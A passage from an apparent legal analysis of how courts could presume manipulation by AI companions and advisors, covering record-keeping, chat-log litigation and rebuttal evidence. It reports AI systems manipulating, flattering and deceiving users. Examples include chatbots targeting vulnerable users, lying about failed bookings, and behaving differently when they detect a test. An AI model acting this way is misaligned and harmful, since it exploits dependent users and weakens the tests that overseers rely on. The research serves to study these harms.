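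The result is less reassuring about AI companions and money. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained, and it had to wait for someone to mention jobs or the economy, whereas a companion can mention its own loneliness in any conversation. None of their participants had a relationship with the chatbot like Tomás's with his companion. They did find that effective persuasion tends to be visible, which should help honest claimants because the transcript will usually contain an appeal they can point to. But an appeal is not lawful just because it is visible, as in *Thorne v Kennedy*, where the property developer stated his terms quite openly.

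### Counting the mistakes

None of this shows the share, p, of suspicious dealings that manipulation caused. We can still calculate how large p would have to be for the presumption to reduce mistakes, using invented figures for how often courts go wrong.

Suppose that 1,000 claims satisfy the conditions for the presumption. If the burden of proof stays with the user, 80 percent of the true claims fail for lack of evidence and 2 percent of the false ones succeed. If the burden shifts to the provider, only 10 percent of the true claims fail, but 20 percent of the false ones succeed because some honest providers cannot prove their innocence. The share of cases decided wrongly is then 0.8p + 0.02(1 − p) without the shift, and 0.1p + 0.2(1 − p) with it. If p is 30 percent, there are 300 true claims and 700 false ones, with these results:

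| Who bears the burden | True claims that fail | False claims that succeed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 240 | 14 | 254 |
| Provider | 30 | 140 | 170 |

Shifting the burden prevents 84 mistakes even though most of the claims are false, because it lets another 70 percent of the true claims succeed but only another 18 percent of the false ones. If p is the share of claims that are true, the two rules produce equal numbers of mistakes when 0.7p = 0.18(1 − p), or when p is about 20 percent. Above that share, the presumption improves on the ordinary rule, even if it is wrong more often than not. This result depends largely on access to evidence, since the ordinary rule performs so badly only because users cannot get the proof.

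The total counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, as the ordinary civil standard of proof roughly does. Someone might reasonably think that making an honest company pay for manipulation is twice as bad as leaving a manipulated user without a remedy. The weighted totals would then be 268 with the burden on the user and 310 with it on the provider, so the shift would do more harm than good unless p was above about 34 percent. Someone who cares more about protecting users might reverse the weights, because a large company can absorb a wrong decision more easily than a pensioner can. The shift would then be worthwhile if p was above about 11 percent.

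An easier rule would also attract more claims. Suppose it brings in another 500, of which 50 are true. With the burden on the provider, 5 of those true claims fail and 90 of the false ones succeed, which raises the total mistakes from 170 to 265, slightly more than the 254 under the ordinary rule. But under the ordinary rule, the 50 people with true claims would never have sued and would have had no remedy. If their cases also count as mistakes, the ordinary rule's total rises to 304, and shifting the burden still produces fewer mistakes. If the easier rule brought in 1,000 extra claims with the same 50 true ones among them, its total would be 365, which is worse than the ordinary rule whether or not those 50 cases are counted.

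The conditions for raising the presumption therefore matter at least as much as how common manipulation is. Suppose a provider's system has manipulated 50 of 1,000 dependent users into spending money. If the conditions cover 40 of those 50 and only 95 of the other 950, about 30 percent of the resulting claims are true, although only 5 percent of the users were manipulated. If looser conditions cover the same 40 but 285 of the others, the share falls to about 12 percent and the presumption makes matters worse. This is the strongest practical reason for requiring a dealing that calls for explanation.

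The value of p also depends on how the law defines the wrong. If the companion's pleading influenced Anna but she would have spent the money anyway, her claim could be true in England but false under the Restatement's definition. The same events could therefore justify the presumption in one country but not in another.

Nobody knows whether the real figure is above or below 20 percent. It is probably highest where an app with a record of pleading with users makes an emotional appeal and a dependent user immediately spends far more than usual, and very low where a user says that months of ordinary conversation changed his opinions. In cases between these, a court or legislature that wants to shift the burden will have to rely mainly on the provider's better access to evidence or on a policy of protecting users.

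Relying on the provider's access to evidence makes sense only if an honest provider can use that evidence. The calculation assumed that honest providers would defeat 80 percent of the false claims. If they had deleted the conversations, or had never recorded which version of the model was running, they might defeat only half. At p = 30 percent, the shift would then produce 380 mistakes per 1,000 claims instead of 170, and p would have to exceed about 41 percent for the presumption to help.

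## Keeping records that can settle a claim

An honest provider needs much more evidence than the conversation itself. Suppose Tomás, the invented user in Cork, had once asked his companion to play a dying poet, and it kept up the part for months. That would be a good explanation for why it told him it felt itself fading. But the provider might instead have been testing whether frightened companions sell more upgrades. The transcript of that night would look the same in either case.

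A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is and then picking one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities depend on the model's training and on everything in its input, much of which the user never sees. A transcript can prove what the companion said, but it includes only part of that input, so it can't prove why the companion said it.

### What a court would need

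To reconstruct the conversation, a court would need at least nine records.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Full exchange, with times, notifications and any replies the user had the system redo | Shows what the companion said, what Tomás had asked for and how soon afterwards he paid |
| Model version | The model on sale at the time of the trial may behave quite differently |
| System prompt, meaning the provider's standing instructions to the model | May tell the companion to plead with users, or forbid it |
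| Memory contents at that moment | Show whether the companion was drawing on his brother's death or an old role-play |
| Sampling settings | Control how random the choice of words is, which bears on whether the reply was typical or a fluke |
| Safety interventions | Show whether a filter flagged, blocked or rewrote a message, and whether staff acted on it |
| Commercial instructions | Reveal sales targets, promoted products and payments from other companies |
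| Experiment assignment | Shows which version of a test Tomás got, and what other users got instead |
| Aims used in training | Show whether the provider rewarded the model for long conversations, renewals or something harmless |

Experts who later rerun the conversation will need the settings, but even then they may get different words, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which word the model produces. So the provider has to save the conversation itself, along with the system's memory as it was at the time, since many systems keep rewriting their notes about a user.

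Commercial instructions may not be in the system prompt. A separate program might have sorted the list of funds by commission before Ruth's AI advisor received it, in which case the fault lay in that program rather than the model. Training aims are even harder to record, because a provider may never have written them down as aims. The best evidence of them is probably the instructions the provider gave to the people who rated replies and the measurements it used to decide which model to release.

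Most of this changes rarely, so a provider can save each model, prompt and experiment once, give it a number and attach the numbers to every reply. The messages are also small. If Tomás and his companion exchanged 200 messages a night for 400 nights, at 300 bytes each, the text would take up about 24 megabytes, no more than a handful of phone photographs. Recorded speech would need far more space. For text, the main objection to keeping everything is privacy, not storage.

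A provider that uses another company's model should not assume that the developer keeps a copy of the conversations. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company removes text sent through its API (the interface that other companies' apps use) from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires otherwise. For some business customers, it never logs the text.

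### How long, and in whose hands

Thirty days is much too short a time to keep records for this kind of claim. Anna's daughter found out about the spending after six months, and Miss Allcard sued six years after leaving the sisterhood. The EU's new product liability rules generally give claimants three years to sue after they learn of the damage and its cause, up to ten years after the product went on the market. But keeping everyone's intimate conversations for ten years because a few people might sue would do more harm than good.

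It makes more sense to keep the two kinds of record for different periods. Prompts, model versions and descriptions of experiments reveal little about any user, so a provider could keep them for ten years. It could keep conversations for perhaps two years, or longer if the user complains or asks it to. Two years is a compromise, and would have been too short to help Miss Allcard.

It would be cheapest for the provider to keep the records, but the provider is also the likely defendant. An outside custodian would be more independent, although it would cost money and give hackers a second target. Users could keep their own records, but people lose phones and forget passwords.

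If the provider does hold the records, it can at least make tampering evident. A hash function turns any record into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if someone alters a single comma. The provider then links the fingerprints in a chain:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, fₙ)

Here H is the hash function, fₙ is the fingerprint of the nth record, and hₙ is the value of the chain after that record. If someone alters the 50th record, every value from the 50th onwards stops matching. The provider deposits the latest value with an outsider each day, so it cannot recalculate the whole chain unnoticed.

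This method still allows deletion, because the provider can erase a record and keep only its fingerprint. Before taking the fingerprint, the provider should mix a secret random number into the record, and later erase that number along with the record. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint. The method can show that nobody changed a record after the deposit, but not that the record was true or complete when the provider made it.

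Users should be able to download a copy of their records, signed digitally by the provider, that includes the version numbers and their experiment assignments. Unlike a screenshot, a signed copy is hard to fake and hard for the provider to dismiss as fake.

Retired models are also worth preserving, because a model cannot be rerun from a description. Storing a model costs little compared with training it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, mostly for reasons unrelated to litigation. The weights are of limited use without the software that ran them. A companion app operator that rents its model cannot preserve it, so its contract would have to require the developer to do so.

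### Three ways to keep conversations

Full logging gives a court the most evidence. It records the slow growth of a relationship, which a user needs to show to prove dependence, and the provider does not have to guess which conversations will matter. It also creates the collection of users' secrets that is most attractive to hackers, advertisers and opposing lawyers.

A provider could instead keep logs only around certain events. If the event is a safety alert, the log will miss any manipulation that the provider's filter does not detect, perhaps including the "one more thing" farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Payment is a better trigger, since a provider always knows when it has received money. The provider could store recent conversations temporarily and save the previous three months of them whenever a user spends far more than usual. This would have saved the conversations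 from Tomás's six weeks of purchases, but lost most of those from the 14 months that made him dependent.

The third choice is to encrypt the conversations with a key that only the user holds. The provider stores them but cannot read them, and nor can anyone who buys or hacks the provider. The model still has to process readable text during the conversation, so users must trust the provider not to keep a readable copy. At trial, a user might unlock only the conversations that help her, so a court should require her to unlock the whole relevant period or none of it. If she dies before the trial, as Gwyneth Robinson did, the key may be lost. Splitting a spare key between two independent custodians would help.

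For AI companions, the best arrangement is probably to encrypt conversations and keep separate technical records that the provider can read. This protects users reasonably well and lets the provider defend itself if someone sues. The main drawback is that staff could no longer search old conversations for signs of harm.

### What the law requires now

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act don't cover most companions and advisors. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A companion that infers emotions from a user's voice may be a listed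 use, but a text-only companion generally isn't, and neither is Ruth's investment advisor. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires logs of events relevant to risk and monitoring, not necessarily every word of a conversation.

An operator could comply with New York's and California's laws on AI companions without saving any conversations. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, New York's statute requires much the same disclosures and suicide protocols as California's. From July 2027, California operators must also report how often they refer people to crisis services. The firm sensibly advises companies to document their systems before litigation forces them to, but companies are not required to follow this advice.

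Data protection law, however, limits how much providers can keep. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, a company may collect only the personal data it needs and keep it only as long as it needs it. Users can ask for copies, and often for deletion. Keeping every intimate conversation in case somebody sues is hard to reconcile with these rules. A statute that required specific records would give providers a much stronger legal basis for keeping them.

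Two exceptions apply to legal claims. A company can refuse to delete data it needs to bring or defend a claim. A user can also require a company to keep data it no longer wants if she needs it for a claim, though this right is less well known. Anna should send that request before she sends anything else.

American courts require a party to stop deleting relevant evidence once litigation is reasonably foreseeable, and English lawyers must tell their clients to preserve documents as soon as litigation is contemplated. A message from Tomás to customer support, complaining of manipulation and demanding €6,200 back, might well trigger either duty. But a provider that routinely deletes records after 30 days may have none left by then, without having broken any rule.

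### When evidence is missing

Courts have long held missing evidence against the party responsible for its absence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. Since the goldsmith would not produce them, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Lawyers now call such an assumption an adverse inference.

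American federal courts are more cautious about electronic records. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party should have preserved information for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost information that cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, or tell the jury that it may or must do so, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence and was not merely careless. The rule does not apply to a provider that never recorded its system prompts, because that provider has not lost any records.

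The English case *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010) is a more useful precedent. A shipping company had failed in its duty to measure noise levels on its ships, which left a deafness claim without proper evidence. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes a claim hard to prove risks adverse findings. If AI providers had a legal duty to keep logs, those that failed to keep them would face the same risk.

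Moving the burden of persuasion to the provider has a similar effect, but without any inquiry into why the records are missing. This is harsh on a provider that deleted everything because privacy law required it to.

### The order to keep everyone's chats

The largest dispute over chatbot records so far arose from a copyright lawsuit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and that other news organisations joined. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and much of the evidence was in users' conversations.

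In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve them without a court order. So Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

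The order covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid accounts and most business use of the API, but not Enterprise or Edu customers or data that OpenAI never stored. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promise to delete chats within 30 days and that the newspapers were speculating about what they might find. It kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* recounts that Wang declined within days to reconsider.

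The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties agreed to, ended the general preservation duty on September 26, 2025. OpenAI agreed to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to a list of websites. For four and a half months, ChatGPT users had been unable to have their data deleted because of a lawsuit that most of them had nothing to do with.

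Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, which OpenAI called an invasion of privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang found OpenAI had not shown how users were at risk, given the removal of those details and a protective order limiting use of the logs. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected so much. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and put off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

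In a motion filed that July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations or compressing them so that nobody could search them, some of them after the preservation order. They also alleged that the company had told the court it could not readily search its logs and training data, though its own witness later admitted that it could. They asked Wang to find that the logs would have shown systematic copying, to stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and to tell the jury. These are allegations, and Wang does not seem to have ruled on them. Obtaining an adverse inference is expensive. By their own count, the newspapers had already been through at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings, and Anna could not pay for that much litigation.

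A claim like hers would raise a much smaller privacy problem, because the main evidence is her own conversations and she wants the court to see them. The problem returns if she asks for other users' chats to show that the companion pleads with everyone. Removing names protects people less well in those chats, since someone who has told a companion about his brother's death, his job and his town may still be easy to recognise.

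### Character.AI's chats go up for sale

Intimate records can also outlast the company that promised to protect them. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and sought to sell its assets. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address, and the company had also given some users risk scores. People had talked to "therapist" and "physician" characters about suicide and eating disorders. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, cites a test in which a therapist character promised to keep everything "just between you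 and me".

Forty-two attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour deletion requests, and could pass the data on. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that under the sale contract the company's privacy assurances lapsed at closing. The contract also called for a court order that would let the chats move without fresh consent and free the buyer from liability for earlier "user interactions".

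The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, won the auction in December with an offer of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that this was a sale to a data buyer and said the chats would move so that users could keep their accounts and histories. It also said that under-18 users' accounts and data would not transfer. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

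The states object on privacy grounds, but a sale on the November terms would also damage manipulation claims. The buyer would get the conversations and the models while the liability stayed with the bankrupt company, so a user would have to get her evidence from a business with no stake in the case. Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale protects children's privacy, but families may lose the proof they need if the old company then deletes the data. It also does not protect a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. A court approving such a sale could require someone to keep the records available to claimants under seal. Encrypting the conversations with users' own keys would have prevented much of the trouble, because a buyer could not have read them.

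### Should the conversations be privileged?

While OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "AI privilege". *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports his view that people should be able to talk to an AI as they would to a lawyer or doctor. A privilege lets someone withhold a communication from a court, however relevant it is. But in February 2026 a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged.

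Robbins argues in *Against an AI Privilege* that the existing privileges protect relationships with people who owe an enforceable duty of secrecy. Lawyers and therapists can lose their licences for breaching it, whereas an AI provider can change its terms of service. Diaries are as intimate as chats and have no privilege. Robbins also expects companies to run awkward documents through a chatbot to hide them, and providers to use the privilege to shield their systems from scrutiny.

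The best argument for a privilege is that some people confide in AI because they cannot afford a therapist, and may stop if a court could read what they wrote. Robbins accepts the concern but would address it with confidentiality laws that limit what providers may keep and do with sensitive chats. Judges could still read the chats in private, black out passages or restrict who sees them.

Robbins is right about the relationship, but whether a privilege would shield providers depends on who holds it. A client, not her lawyer, decides whether to waive attorney-client privilege. If users held an AI privilege on the same terms, Anna could waive it and the provider could not object. She would have more trouble getting other users' conversations to prove a pattern. Robbins's remedy also includes short default retention periods, so a user who realises after a year that something was wrong would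 find no records left.

### Where records would still fail

A provider could keep only the records that favour it. In the *Raine* case, the family had the full conversations and could put OpenAI's favourable examples in context. If a provider saved only the messages that its safety filter had handled well, the court would see the product's caring responses but not its failures. The remedy is to set the retention rule in advance, apply it to every user and number the messages so that gaps are visible.

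Even honest companies will lose system prompts, because many apps build a new one for each reply from a character description, some remembered facts, a promotion and a few safety rules. Saving the template is not enough, because the court needs the text that reached the model. If the only evidence is an engineer's recollection of what the prompt probably contained, a judge should give it little weight.

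Other records will survive but be too painful to use. Tomás may drop a good claim because he does not want the company's lawyers reading what he said about his brother. The provider may say that its prompts are trade secrets. Courts can restrict both his messages and the prompts to lawyers and independent experts, which limits the harm from disclosure, but strangers would still read his messages.

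Some users delete their own chats. Anna might do it out of embarrassment on the evening her daughter finds out, before she has thought of suing anyone. That should not count against her or against the provider, which only did what she asked. Payment dates, message counts and her experiment assignment might survive and provide enough evidence. If she deleted the chats after deciding to sue, she would have broken her own duty to preserve evidence, and a court would have good reason to refuse her the presumption. A provider could avoid many of these disputes by offering departing users who have spent thousands of pounds a sealed copy of their records before erasing them.

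## Rebutting the presumption with evidence of conduct, advice and experiments

Good records rebut the presumption only if they show that the user decided freely, or that the provider's system did not manipulate her. Judges have often cared more about whether the person decided freely. Miss Skinner's good behaviour would not have rebutted the presumption in *Allcard v Skinner*, and on that reasoning a provider could prove that its companion had always been honest and still lose. On Lord Nicholls's view, however, evidence of good conduct answers the presumption directly.

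A careful provider would therefore want evidence of both. No court seems to have decided what would be enough to rebut the presumption in an AI case, but most traditional forms of rebuttal are easy to adapt.

### Advice, disclosure and spending limits

Suppose Tomás's provider had paused his purchases once they passed €1,000 and paid for half an hour with a money adviser of his choice. Under *Inche Noriah*, advice counts for little if the adviser does not know the important facts. This adviser would need to know what Tomás earned, what he had already spent, and that his companion had told him it was fading. The adviser should also tell him that the companion would keep running whether or not he bought an upgrade. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls expected a solicitor to meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and explain in plain language that she had a choice. The equivalent for Tomás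 would be a conversation with a person while the companion was switched off.

Human advice might cost the provider €100, which is reasonable before someone spends €6,200 but far too much before a €15 renewal. It is therefore a practical safeguard only for large transactions, or for small ones that add up to a large sum within a few weeks.

Disclosure suits AI advisors better than companions. Ruth complains that the provider hid an interest, so it could have answered much of her complaint by telling her, before she moved the money, that its sister company ran the new fund and that switching would cost her about $400 a year. A sentence in the terms of service about "relationships with third parties" would not have done this. Tomás always knew that the provider received his money, so disclosing that would have changed nothing.

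A cooling-off period gives the user time to think. EU consumers can already withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but they often lose that right for digital content if they agree to receive it immediately. A companion may also keep influencing the user during the period. If Tomás's companion thanks him every night for saving its life, two weeks will not help him reconsider. The provider would have to stop the companion from mentioning the purchase and be able to prove that it had done so.

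Spending limits are good evidence for the provider if the user set them while calm and could raise them only after a delay, say a week. They also bind the provider, which gives up some income by enforcing them. But if the companion encouraged Tomás to raise his limit, the limit would help his case, not the provider's.

Finally, the provider could show that it gained nothing. If Ruth's provider had refunded the extra fund charges, it would have had little reason to steer her. A court should also look for indirect gains, since a company that earns nothing from a purchase may still use growing sales to attract investors. And in *Allcard*, even a recipient who kept nothing for herself could not rebut the presumption.

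### Warnings, clicks and second opinions from an AI

A warning on the screen would be much cheaper. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well one works. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book to receive, and secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time when they used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and 26.8 percent of the time when they used a chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first. The figure rose to 61.2 percent when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

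Another group learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5 percent of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the unwarned group. Evidence that a provider displayed such a label therefore does little to show that the user chose freely.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a provider did not manipulate users. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7 percent of people chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6 percent reported noticing any bias.

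The experiment does suggest a better safeguard. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the groups that had met a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had kept it still wanted it. After a large purchase, a provider could similarly tell the user what it gained from the sale and what sales instructions it gave the companion, then offer a full refund. Keeping the purchase would be much better evidence than clicking on a warning beforehand, but it would not be conclusive, because Tomás might refuse the refund for fear of hurting his companion.

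A second AI could also warn the user during the conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them and promoting particular brands. For some of them, a separate AI, shown as an animated dog, watched the conversation and warned them when it detected manipulation. These people followed 53.7 percent of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 percent in a group without the dog.

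The other versions, including teaching people about manipulative tactics in advance and requiring them to write a response to each warning, did not significantly reduce compliance. This is discouraging for any provider that hopes to rely on having users type "I understand". The study was small, with about 30 people in each group, and even with the most effective warning, people still followed more than half of the recommendations.

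People's awareness of manipulation was also a poor guide to their behaviour. Eighty percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the group that resisted best did not flag significantly more than the others. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which disclosure changed people's opinion of AI-generated content more readily than it changed what they selected or shared. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) evaluates another warning interface by whether users' beliefs shift, which is closer to what a court needs to know than whether they remember seeing a warning.

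Advice from a second AI could count as supporting evidence if it reached the user before she decided, took account of the important facts, and came from a company with no stake in the sale. Under California's rule for carers, an attorney who has a business relationship with the beneficiary is not independent, and a second chatbot from the same provider would fail a similar test. It is doubtful whether another company's chatbot would qualify if it ran on the same underlying model, because both chatbots might miss the same things. For a purchase as large as Tomás's, a court could reasonably require advice from a human.

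Boilerplate should carry almost no weight. Evidence helps a court choose between two explanations only if it is likelier under one of them than under the other:

odds of a free decision after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the decision was free ÷ chance of the evidence if it was not)

Suppose 95 percent of users see the line "AI can make mistakes", whether or not a companion has manipulated them. The likelihood ratio is 1, so showing that a user saw the line doesn't change the odds that she decided freely. Now suppose users meet an independent adviser and then go ahead in 60 percent of cases where they are deciding freely, but in only 20 percent of cases where they are not. If Tomás had done both, the odds that he decided freely would triple. These percentages are invented, but the same comparison works for any kind of rebuttal.

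### Ranking the technical evidence

Evidence about the system itself varies greatly in how closely it bears on one user's claim. The table begins with the most remote.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may not answer the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | What the provider wanted to happen | Staff may have ignored them, and the model may not have behaved as they required |
| Design documents | What the provider decided to build, and why | Training can produce behaviour that nobody designed |
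| Benchmark scores | How a model responds to a fixed set of test prompts | The product adds its own instructions and memory |
| Outside audits | How the whole product behaved when independent experts tested it | The experts' conversations may not resemble the user's |
| Randomised product tests | How much a feature changed real users' behaviour on average | The user may not be average |
| Counterfactual replay | Whether one factor changed the replies in the user's own conversation | The user's reactions are missing |

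This ranking applies to evidence that a provider offers in its own defence. Remote evidence can still be decisive against the provider. An email proposing to frighten lonely customers into buying upgrades would be damning without any experiment, but a policy against frightening them would be weak evidence in the provider's favour because almost every company would have one.

### What manipulation tests measure

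*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known benchmark for manipulative design, uses 660 prompts, written with help from language models, to provoke six kinds of behaviour. These include "user retention", or fostering a false sense of friendship, and "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the model to summarise or rephrase. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three of them also judged all the answers. The unwanted behaviour appeared in 48 percent of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 30 to 61 percent. User retention appeared in 77 percent of the relevant answers and sycophancy, or dishonest agreement with the user, in 13 percent.

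These figures are of limited use in court. The prompts were designed to provoke bad behavior, so the rates do not describe ordinary conversations, and the models are now well out of date. More importantly, Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private system prompts that companies add to their products. A companion app could use a model with an excellent score and instruct it to plead with anyone who tries to leave.

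Later tests have come closer to measuring real influence. *AI Watchdog* used five of DarkBench's six categories in live conversations with people. Participants flagged only 4 percent of the sycophantic messages, yet followed the accompanying recommendations 77 percent of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also mention ImpactBench, which uses long simulated conversations to assess what models write and estimate what happens to users.

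The largest of the recent tests on people comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the split with the model, and divided the sum again. They could then stake a small bonus on their choice.

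The researchers gave every model a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. They told some models to use manipulative tactics and told others only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for one, and 8.8 percent did when they had not. A provider therefore cannot rebut the presumption just by proving that it never told the model to manipulate anyone.

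More manipulative language did not reliably change more minds. Both versions of the model usually influenced people more than the cards did in finance and policy, but the two versions did not differ significantly on most measures. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, though the model may have tried guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone. The correlation fits De Freitas and colleagues' finding that begging was the weakest of the farewells they tested. A court should not use a count of manipulative phrases to infer whether the user's decision was free.

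The results also varied between countries and subjects. The model was most effective in finance, which is relevant to Ruth, but the researchers did not test companionship, which they list as a subject for future work.

AI developers now publish tests of this kind when they release models, and the caveats they include are useful to a court. Google DeepMind (2026) uses its manipulation studies to track whether someone could misuse a model to change people's beliefs systematically and cause severe harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a September report on the two models' testing, describes a test of whether a version without safeguards could run an influence campaign. That version scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets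 were simulated.

That test concerns people who use a model to manipulate others. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) covers the same problem with a benchmark of 110 prompts for an AI agent. Half are requests for help deceiving, isolating or pressuring someone, and half are requests for help against such treatment. A provider could get a perfect score on this benchmark and still sell an AI companion that manipulates its own users by pleading with them.

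Anthropic's report also found that Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew were false, when it judged the harm to be low. This finding matters more for companion apps, because an operator that told such a model to say it was frightened could not blame the model alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. The new model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these and on the five other tests for that age group. OpenAI warns that it chose difficult cases, so the scores do not estimate how often problems occur in normal use. The tests could help OpenAI answer a teenager's claim, but they would have little bearing on Anna's, and even less if she had used another company's app built on the same model.

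An outside audit of the whole product would avoid some of these problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) argues that testing a model alone can miss what happens once people use it within a larger system. The auditor would need access to the real prompts, memory and sales instructions. The auditor should also choose the conversations without consulting the provider, which could otherwise select favorable ones and leave the audit with little value as evidence.

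### Why a good average does not answer one user's claim

An average can hide very bad treatment of a few people, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models over repeated rounds. Each time, the model talked to simulated users, another model supplied the users' approval or disapproval, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

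In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist. The researchers described 2 percent of the users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged harmful desires such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage such desires in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers changed only the description of a user's character in a conversation, the chatbot's advice changed.

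The obvious safeguards worked poorly. The chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved test scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to lie about failed bookings. When the researchers filtered the worst conversations out of its training, it stopped lying and began to discourage people from booking.

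These simulations used models that are now old, so they do not show that any commercial product targets vulnerable users. Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI found in 2025 that feedback from real users had probably made a model more sycophantic, though it did not report that the model singled out a minority. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It also reported that the model's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had affected behaviour only modestly so far. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, its good test scores are weaker evidence of how it treated Anna.

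Even an accurate average is weak evidence about a small group. Suppose an AI companion pressures only recently bereaved users, who make up 2 percent of its users, and pressures all of them. An auditor who read one conversation from each of 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13 percent chance of finding no pressure, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. If she instead used test accounts and none of them posed as a bereaved user, she would find no pressure however many conversations she read.

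The provider should therefore report results separately for people like the claimant. For Anna, these would be lonely users who had talked to the companion daily for months. If this group makes up 2 percent of users, a random sample of 10,000 would include about 200 of them, enough to detect a large problem.

### When a provider's tests count against it

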